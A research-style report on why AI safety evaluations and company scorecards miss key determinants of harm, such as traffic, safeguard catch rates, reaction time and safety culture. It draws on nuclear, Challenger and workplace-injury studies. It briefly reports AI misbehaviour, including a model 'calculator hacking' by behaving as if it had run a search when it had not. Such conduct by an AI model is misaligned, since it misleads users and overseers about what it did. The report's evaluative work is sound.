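# Determinants of AI Safety Outcomes That Are Left Unmeasured

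## What AI safety tests measure and what else decides the outcome

AI safety testing means checking whether an artificial intelligence system behaves in ways that could hurt people, usually before its developer releases it. Most published testing concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Testers give the model a prepared set of requests, grade its answers and publish a score. But the same model can do far more damage at one company than at another, because harm also depends on who uses the model and for what, on the filters and monitors around it, and on what the company's staff do when something goes wrong.

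Outsiders learn about AI safety mainly from a few kinds of document. The smallest unit in these documents is the evaluation, a structured test of a model or system that usually produces a score. In Challenging Prompts, a current example, OpenAI collects real user requests that led earlier models to misbehave, gives them to the new model, and publishes the percentage of unsafe answers in categories such as hate, self-harm and extremism (Williams, Sheahan et al., *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

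A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a new model, collecting many evaluations in one place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out in September, and a card for version 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the November card section by section, covering biological threats, cyberattacks, safeguards, how the model behaves when it uses software tools, and a capability report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

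The card is based on a safety framework, the company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Most are built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection. In the edition METR quotes, OpenAI's framework sets one threshold at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. All twelve companies include some provision for accountability, but only eight name conditions under which they would halt development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example,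 lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares nine AI companies. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in six domains. The reviewers used 37 indicators and relied mostly on public material, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Five of the nine companies also completed a survey from the institute.

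In this report, a safety outcome is harm that an AI system causes or contributes to, or harm that somebody avoided. A determinant is a factor that changes how likely or how severe a harmful outcome is. An indicator is something observable that people record as a sign of a determinant or an outcome. For example, if a filter screens a chatbot's answers, the share of dangerous answers it stops is a determinant. A line in a company's report confirming that the filter exists is an indicator, and that line can be true even if the filter stops only half of the dangerous answers.

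### From a model's answer to a harm

Whether an AI system causes harm depends first on the requests it receives. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users raise mental health emergencies. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these rates into numbers of users. About 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same model could encounter almost no such conversations in specialist accounting software. A system's deployment context includes who uses it, for what purpose, in what setting and with what other safeguards.

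The model's response comes next, and it is the part that evaluations cover. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the source of those estimates, OpenAI also estimated that its updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across a range of mental health topics. That is a large improvement in the failure rate, but if the number of such conversations tripled, a 65% reduction in the rate would not lower the total number of failures.

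Safeguards then stop some of what the model would otherwise do. Products built on the same model can have different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos, so the two products differ in their users as well as their safeguards.

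Finally, the outcome depends on whether and how the company reacts. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for a possible breach of its usage policy. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not refer it to the police. In February 2026, Canadian police alleged, the account's holder killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, OpenAI explained that it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for referral required. OpenAI has since changed its policy in ways that it says would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).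 Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings, but the decision depended on a threshold for human reviewers, which a test of ChatGPT's answers does not measure.

### Two companies, one model

The first three steps multiply. If a model receives N risky requests a day and answers a share p of them unsafely, and the safeguards catch a share c of those unsafe answers, then N × p × (1 − c) unsafe answers get through each day. For example, companies A and B might run the same model, which answers unsafely once in every 100,000 risky requests.

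| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Unsafe answers a day | 10 | 100 |
| Share the safeguards catch | 90% | 50% |
| Unsafe answers that get through | 1 | 50 |

A and B have identical test scores, but B gives users fifty times as many unsafe answers because it has ten times the traffic and its safeguards miss five times the share of unsafe answers. A better model that halved p would still leave B with 25 unsafe answers a day, while copying A's safeguards would leave 10. Reaction time also matters. If A's staff need fifty days to notice and repair the fault and B's need one, each company will have let through fifty unsafe answers by the time it makes the repair.

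Treating p as a fixed property of the model is an important simplification. Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, graded samples of real ChatGPT traffic from four models in the GPT-5 series. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's weeks in service than between one model and its successor. They warn that OpenAI was also adjusting the system during those weeks, including the standing instructions it gives the model, which complicates the comparison, but in either case something other than the choice of model was affecting the rate.

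A failure this rare is also hard to detect in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 risky requests has a 99% chance of finding no failures. A model that fails ten times as often would still show none in about nine out of ten such tests. Testers would need roughly 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one unsafe answer from A and B's model.

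Asking a model each question only once hides risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 openly harmful requests. Judged on their single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. One user would rarely ask the same question 10,000 times, but that is a modest number of attempts across all the users of a large service.

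### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers who study accidents in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries have long treated safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and can't be determined from any single part. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this view to AI. They stress that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Company B, for example, has a model as good as its rival's, a filter that may work exactly as designed, and heavy traffic that is a commercial success. They regard benchmark results as properties of a component, necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. A 2023 framework by Weidinger and colleagues, summarised in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), similarly separates testing the model alone, studying people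 as they use it, and assessing effects on society that emerge only at scale. The weakness of the systems view is its breadth. Kroll and colleagues count incentives, procurement, cultural beliefs and political-economic forces as parts of an AI system, and such a long list gives an evaluator little idea where to start. The model also still matters under this view, since p multiplies everything after it.

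### How a factor goes missing

A determinant can be absent from evaluations and scorecards in four ways, and the remedy differs for each.

Sometimes nobody measures a factor that affects safety. For example, a company could easily log how many days pass between an employee's warning and a decision on it. But audits of how AI companies organise their safety work are still uncommon, and if no one counts the days, auditors have no figure to review.

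In other cases, the developer measures a factor but does not publish the results. Only AI developers have recent, representative records of what users ask and how models reply, which are the best evidence of how a model will behave in use. Williams and colleagues published failure rates from OpenAI's records and also tested how well an outsider could forecast such rates without them. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply. Its forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent private conversations, and by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Outside estimates are therefore less accurate but still have some value.

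A poor proxy is harder to spot than a missing measurement, because it produces a number that looks relevant. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of extremist content in real use rose about eighteen-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, while the Challenging Prompts score for extremism was 0.0% unsafe for both models. Rates that low rest on very few flagged replies, so the multiple is rough, but the test was wrong in other categories too. Help with violent wrongdoing became less common in use over the same period, while its test score got worse. Across the thirteen cases in which a real rate changed by half or more, Challenging Prompts got the direction of change right in seven. Three of its six misses were for extremism, where the score stayed at zero each time. Deployment simulation got the direction right in twelve, but it badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model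 uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. OpenAI picks the requests in Challenging Prompts for their difficulty, and a stress test need not track everyday frequency, but its scores can mislead readers who take them for a measure of frequency.

A poor proxy can do direct harm when decisions rest on it. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health-care providers used to allocate extra care. Its developers used patients' past medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not notice it in their choice of proxy.

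No adequate method yet exists for measuring some determinants, the clearest example being failures on rare kinds of input. Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest queries in a set grow riskier at a predictable rate as the set gets larger, so a test of 1,000 queries can support a forecast for 100,000. The forecast tends to underestimate the risk when real use contains a kind of request that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states more generally that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict how the model will behave on rare ones.

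A determinant is systematically unmeasured when it is missing for reasons connected with what it is. One reason is the amount of sampling required. Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling took more than three million answers per model, and although they also devised a shortcut that needs ten to twenty times fewer, asking once still takes less work. Another reason is secrecy, since conversation logs contain private matters and an account of how safeguards fail is useful to attackers. Fear of embarrassment also discourages measurement, because a company that carefully records its near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, will appear more dangerous than a competitor that keeps no record. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, which could be because their answers were bad, their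 lawyers were cautious or they were indifferent.

If indicators were missing from a scorecard by chance, the gaps would add noise, and adding more indicators would tend to correct it. When the missing indicators are those that are most expensive to collect or would look worst if published, adding more that are easy to collect and publish leaves the error unchanged and makes the grade look better supported than it is.

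## What current evaluations and scorecards cover and omit

The Future of Life Institute publishes a definition of every indicator in its *AI Safety Index*, so readers can check what the scorecard measures. The July 2026 edition covers Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from system cards, research papers, policy documents and press reports. They also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half about whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts in machine learning and governance then graded the domains closest to their fields. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

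### What the AI Safety Index observes

Some of the 37 indicators record how a model behaves, such as its score on Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark. Others record what a company has written, signed or disclosed, or what it does, for example whether it pays outsiders who find faults in its models. An indicator could also record harm to people. Sorting the indicators by their published definitions gives these totals:

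| Domain | Model behaviour | Published documents | Organisational conduct | Real-world harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Current harms | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Existential safety | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Information sharing | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **All domains** | **5** | **18** | **13** | **1** | **37** |

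The institute does not divide its indicators this way, and several could go in another column. For instance, the indicator on reporting serious incidents to governments is counted as conduct in the table, but it covers a company's commitments as well as its track record. The harm column would stay nearly empty under any reasonable sorting. Its one entry, on major safety incidents and how the company responded to them, is new in this edition.

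Reviewers can weight the indicators in a domain as they like. If they weighted the indicators in each domain equally, documents would account for about 54% of a company's overall grade and its record of real-world harm for just under 2%. Whether the company had endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would count roughly as much as its record of harm.

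The conduct column is also weaker than it looks, because most of the evidence in it comes from the companies. The institute cannot verify their statements, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies, which excludes some important practices. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend to protect their models from theft, so the institute looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of those models. But a company could assess very well how its model might damage other people's networks and still defend its own network badly.

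None of the 37 definitions covers how many risky requests a company receives or what share of unsafe answers its safeguards catch in daily use. These are the two quantities that differed between companies A and B in the earlier example. Only the incident indicator reflects reaction time, and it relies on publicly reported cases.

The institute acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture", meaning the shared assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk in its daily work. Two indicators touch on culture. One concerns whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, which reviewers judge from leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents. The other concerns, among other things, whether a company's published framework provides for a safety-oriented culture. For DeepSeek,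 Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers. This lack of reports is hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff have no complaints or that they are afraid to complain.

The institute also accepts that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates harm, and it advises readers to treat benchmark results as a lower bound on harm. It lists AI-associated psychosis, self-harm, wrongful deaths and the erosion of users' ability to think for themselves among the harms that benchmarks miss. Reviewers use their discretion to correct some of the error, which a formula that averaged the benchmarks could not do. OpenAI, for example, had some of the strongest benchmark results but received only a C for current harms. Reviewers cited a lawsuit in which the family of Adam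 Raine, who died by suicide, alleges that the company removed safeguards over time.

Some evidence is missing because nobody produced it. According to the institute, no company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the reviewers graded. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the AI system's help. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own staff's use of the model, and it reported that outsiders finished some tests only after a period of broad internal use. Any harm during that period would have occurred before the tests meant to anticipate it were complete.

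### What safety frameworks contain

The scorecards depend on how much companies write down, because so much of the evidence comes from documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% if it did not mention the subject. Firm commitments earned higher scores than phrases such as "may consider".

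Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between this combined score and the median is largest in governance, which includes who makes decisions, who audits them and how staff can raise concerns. The combined score there is 75% and the median is 20%, compared with 39% and 17% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have neglected governance practices that already exist in banking and aviation, whereas good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. If so, companies could fix many of the governance omissions now, but the gaps in risk analysis need research.

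Decision rules were the strongest part of governance. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Risk culture was among the weakest parts, and eight companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. xAI scored 50%, with credit for stating that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

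A sentence like xAI's is poor evidence of how its engineers treat risk. A low score is not much better, because a company with careful staff may never have thought to describe them in a policy document. The team warns that its method may underrate companies with strong practices and sparse documents, and overrate those that make detailed promises and break them. The team also scores whether a framework describes a process without judging whether the process is any good. A company could earn a high mark for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

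SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, but the team published its reasoning for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The scores also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

An auditor with access to staff and internal records could tell whether a company's safety practices are as good as its documents suggest. But such audits are uncommon, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to whether it had followed its procedures. A company could pass such a review without showing that its procedures reduce risk.

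### Tests of models, users and society

The tests behind these documents mostly concern the model itself. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses misinformation to illustrate the three levels of testing described earlier. A test of capability measures how often a model produces false statements, a test of human interaction measures whether people believe them, and a test of systemic impact measures whether trust in the news declines. The same false answer might mislead a patient but not a doctor, and only a test of human interaction would detect the difference.

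Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). The team found 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, but few of threats to human autonomy, such as an AI system that gains a person's trust and then nudges them into unsafe behaviour. Families have since filed wrongful-death lawsuits over conversations of that kind.

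*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found that most still centred on the model and neglected its context. Both reviews are now old for this field, and they give every test equal weight, so a benchmark that took a week to build counts as much as a year-long study of users. Developers can also learn a great deal from records of real use, as OpenAI did with its samples of ChatGPT traffic. The percentages are therefore best read as describing the public research available in 2023.

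A model that does better on a capability test can also be more dangerous. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 could tutor a chemistry student well, but the same knowledge could help someone design a weapon, and GPT-2 is too weak to give that help.

### What developers report and what outsiders add

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They looked for disclosures on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report received 0 for a subject it did not evaluate, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete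 result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the difference probably comes from the method. The team found outside studies by searching for these subjects, so a paper on bias would contain a lot about bias, while a developer's report had to cover all seven. The subjects also exclude biological weapons and cyberattacks, which take up much of a modern system card. Even so, the result makes it risky to judge a model's social effects from its developer's report alone.

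Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but some subjects depend on facts that only the developer has. Moderation labour appeared in 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8.06%), and outside studies of it were largely absent too. A researcher who does not know how many people labelled the data, or in which countries, can do little to study the subject. Sometimes even the developer lacks the facts. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some providers of computing power would not give the postcode of their data centre, which makes it hard to estimate the emissions from training a model.

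Reporting has also worsened in some areas. Developers' average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 out of 3 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in the first of those quarters to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some of these averages cover only four models, so a few releases can change them substantially. Small samples are less likely to explain the environmental decline, because no quarterly average has reached 1 since the end of 2022. Developers reported these costs in earlier years, so a lack of methods cannot be the main explanation.

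The team asked developers at companies and non-profits about the reasons in ten interviews in September 2025. One company developer called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad. Another said that their company played down bias because of the political climate, and that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell a product, affected business metrics or were legally required. A third said that sensitive content received more attention because companies already included toxic output in their assessments of reputational risk. Others gave more practical reasons, including a shortage of researchers and the time it takes to design a new evaluation.

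A sample of ten people is too small to show how common each motive is, and few of them came from outside Europe and North America. But they had direct experience of developing, evaluating or governing models, and some of their explanations reflected badly on their own industry. Their accounts also give two different reasons why reports omit information. Developers stopped publishing environmental figures when doing so became awkward, whereas there are no reliable methods for assessing privacy and moderation labour, so even a willing developer would struggle to report on them well.

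Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosure more broadly, with 100 indicators that span a model's whole supply chain, but it covers risk in less detail. According to Reuel and colleagues, the index checks in general terms whether a developer has demonstrated its model's risks or evaluated unintentional harm, and does not score privacy, bias and unequal performance separately. Because the index measures openness, a company could also score highly while disclosing that its system works badly.

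### How the choice of indicators changes the ranking

Four developers appear in the main results of all three scoring exercises. Google's row combines its scores with those of its subsidiary Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, out of 4.3 | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework | Reuel and colleagues: social impact reporting, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 0.51 |
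| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 0.74 |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 1.18 |

The developers' ranking on social impact reporting is the exact reverse of their ranking on safety frameworks. This is partly because the reporting scores average each developer's releases over several years, including older Meta models with thorough documentation. The reporting scores also include environmental costs, on which Meta averaged 2.75 and Anthropic averaged zero, while the assessment of safety frameworks does not.

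Scorecards with more similar aims also differ. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers safety research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The results may both be correct, since they were based on different evidence. But a government or customer choosing a supplier could prefer a different company depending on which scorecard it consulted. None of these scores measures how much harm the supplier's systems cause.

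### Where each determinant goes missing

The next table classifies eleven determinants by the four ways a factor can be absent. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above and describe the usual situation, so individual companies may be exceptions. Safety culture and the authority to stop a release both appear under "poor proxy" because their scores are based largely on what companies have written.

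| Determinant | Nobody measures it | Measured or known, but unpublished | Poor proxy | No adequate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of risky requests | | Companies hold the conversation records | | |
| Failure rate in ordinary use | | Companies can sample real traffic | Scores on deliberately difficult requests | |
| Failures on rare kinds of input | | | | Tests cannot forecast kinds of request they lack |
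| Share of unsafe answers that safeguards stop | | | Descriptions of safeguards in frameworks | |
| Protection of the model from theft | | Companies rarely disclose spending | Assessments of the model's own cyber risks | |
| Risks from staff using a model before release | Outside tests may come too late | | | |
| Time between a warning and a decision | The scorecards have no count of days | | | |
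| Safety culture | | | Framework wording and known whistleblower cases | |
| Authority to stop a release | Few audits examine its use | | Written decision rules | |
| Long-term effects on users | Few tests study people | | | Harm is hard to attribute to one system |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | | Only developers know the staffing details | | Reliable methods are lacking |

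## Safety culture

Scorecards judge the safety culture of AI companies mainly from the wording of policy documents and from whistleblower cases that reach the press. Nuclear power and heavy industry have studied safety culture for decades and have better evidence. The term comes from nuclear power. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that a plant needs a safety culture as well as properly reviewed procedures (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*).

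Safety culture is an organisation's shared assumptions and habits about risk. The most common account of how these form comes from the psychologist Edgar Schein. In his view, a group solves problems, keeps the assumptions that seemed to work, and teaches them to new members as the correct way to think about such problems. A new engineer at an AI company might learn within weeks, without reading it in a handbook, that colleagues investigate when a model fails a safety test, or that they rerun the test until the model passes.

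### Climate, policy and character

Researchers cannot observe assumptions directly, so most studies measure safety climate, which is what staff say, usually in a survey, about the priority of safety at their workplace. The psychologist Dov Zohar defined it in 1980 as workers' overall picture of safety in their organisation, according to a review by Griffin and Curcuruto. Climate is therefore an imperfect indicator of culture, because people may not think to mention a habit that everyone around them shares. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, and many "safety culture surveys" measure climate.

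A company can have an excellent written policy and a poor safety climate. Zohar and Luria (2005) stress that climate reflects the policies managers put into effect, which may differ from those they formally declare. For example, an AI company's policy might require specialists to finish testing a model for biological risks before release. If managers released the last three models with the tests half done, staff would probably report in a survey that release dates come first. Their answers would describe the company's real priorities, which a reader could not learn from the policy.

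Good character does not guarantee a good safety culture either. In 2010, Morrow and colleagues asked workers at 63 US nuclear sites how strongly they agreed with statements about safety. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 6.54 for statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". It averaged 5.07 for statements about management's commitment to safety, including one on whether the station routinely rewards people for reporting safety issues. Almost all workers accepted the duty to speak up, but they were less sure that managers would welcome it. The researchers then compared the answers with eleven measures of plant performance in both 2010 and 2011. Of these 22 comparisons, 13 were statistically significant for management commitment and four for personal responsibility, partly because answers about personal responsibility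 varied so little between plants.

### A reporting channel that nobody uses

Suppose an AI company has a channel for reporting safety concerns that staff can use anonymously. An independent director reads every report, and the company forbids retaliation. Nobody has sent a report in two years.

A company's safety culture consists of what its people do when they notice a problem, and an empty reporting channel is not enough to tell what that is. Staff may have had nothing to report, or they may take problems straight to their managers, who fix them. They may also be afraid, expect no response, or have stopped noticing certain problems. A company with a good safety culture, where managers fix faults on the spot, could have the same policies, reporting channel and number of reports as a company with a bad one, where staff are afraid.

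Investigators can learn more about a company's safety culture by starting from faults that came to light other than through staff reports. If a customer discovered a fault, investigators can ask who inside the company already knew, whom those people told and what happened next. If staff knew about most such faults and reported none of them, that suggests the culture is poor.

Complaints to outsiders are another clue. Nuclear workers in the United States can take their concerns to the plants' regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Morrow and colleagues point out that a sharp rise in these complaints could mean that staff have lost confidence in the plant's own system for handling concerns. In their data, plants with lower survey scores tended to have more complaints the following year. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group, blames severe safety problems at the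 Millstone plant in Connecticut and the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on work environments in which managers ignored or even retaliated against workers who raised concerns.

### How culture leads to accidents

Culture affects whether bad news reaches someone who can act on it. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test in which Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that a rise in interest rates could cause serious losses on the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run on its deposits and led to its collapse. A better test would not have helped, because the original was sound. An AI company could make the same mistake with a test for dangerous capabilities, for instance by putting less effort into drawing out a model's abilities after an unwelcome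 result.

Junior staff often see a problem first, so it also matters whether they can challenge their seniors. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which team training substantially improved safety when it helped people overcome hierarchy and rigid roles. In a good culture, a junior pilot can override a senior one when safety demands it. They add that the override will stand only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Appointing a devil's advocate is a weaker remedy. In experiments on group decisions, this had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or the others regarded it as a procedural exercise.

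The third way culture causes accidents is slower. People come to accept a departure from what they once considered safe because nothing terrible has followed, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructs how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 with a known weakness in its booster rockets.

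Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found an eroded ring. They analysed the damage, judged that the joint still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

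In Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules for accepting risks, so a compliance audit might have found little wrong. The engineers had departed from their own original expectations, revising them one flight at a time. Each safe return also seemed to be stronger evidence of safety than it was. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, but even if a fault destroys one flight in 25 on average, there is a 38% chance that the first 24 flights will all succeed.

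Nobody presented available data that could have strengthened the engineers' case. The debate that evening concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at flights without ring damage, and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

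Kroll and colleagues cite the Challenger disaster as a case in which permission to dissent was not enough. The engineers were free to object and did so repeatedly, but pressure at both NASA and the contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

### Evidence from workplace injuries

Case histories can show how culture might cause an accident, but not how often it does, so researchers have compared climate surveys with injury records across many workplaces. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of the causes of accidents at work. In the 13 samples that compared whole work groups or organisations (421 in all), the correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.34, or −0.39 after adjustment for measurement error. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so −0.39 corresponds to about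 15%.

For individual workers, in samples totaling 27,639 people, the correlation was only −0.14, which accounts for 2% of the variation. One explanation is that a view the whole group shares is a better guide to how the workplace runs than one person's impression. Another is that most individuals have no accident in a given year, whereas accident totals vary more between groups, which makes a relationship easier to detect at the group level.

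Conscientious people also tended to have fewer accidents (a correlation of −0.26), so a company should not ignore whom it hires. But safety climate seems to matter more for voluntary acts, such as helping colleagues and raising concerns, than for following compulsory rules. Among groups, its correlation was 0.59 with voluntary safety behaviour and 0.40 with compliance. The margins of error overlap, but individual workers showed the same pattern. If the pattern is real, a company that checks only whether staff follow procedures will miss the behaviour that depends most on climate.

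Self-reported accidents could have distorted these results, because a disgruntled worker might both criticise management and remember more injuries. But among groups, the relationship was at least as strong with medical and official records (−0.42) as with workers' reports (−0.21, from only two samples).

### Whether accidents change the survey answers

Many of the studies measured safety climate after the injuries had happened. A worker who has just seen a colleague break an arm may well think less of the company's safety efforts, so the accident could explain the survey answer. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a recent example, based on a 2017–2018 survey of US fire departments. Among more than 17,000 firefighters and paramedics, each extra point out of 100 for supervisors' support for safety was associated with 5% lower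 odds of injury. But the same questionnaire asked about injuries in the previous 12 months, so the injuries happened before respondents rated their supervisors.

In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) compared studies that measured the safety climate of a group or organisation before injuries occurred with studies that measured it afterwards. The correlation between climate and injuries was −0.24 when climate was measured first and −0.29 when the injuries came first. Both estimates come from about ten small samples, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error. Safety climate and injuries probably influence each other.

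The −0.24 is the more relevant figure for using a survey as a warning. It corresponds to about 6% of the variation in injuries. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58% of workplaces with a below-average climate would later have above-average injuries, compared with 42% of the rest. A regulator could use that difference to decide where to look first, but not to declare a particular workplace safe. The strength of the relationship also varied greatly between workplaces, and predictions weakened as the period for counting injuries grew longer. An AI company that hires quickly and often changes its teams would need to repeat a survey frequently.

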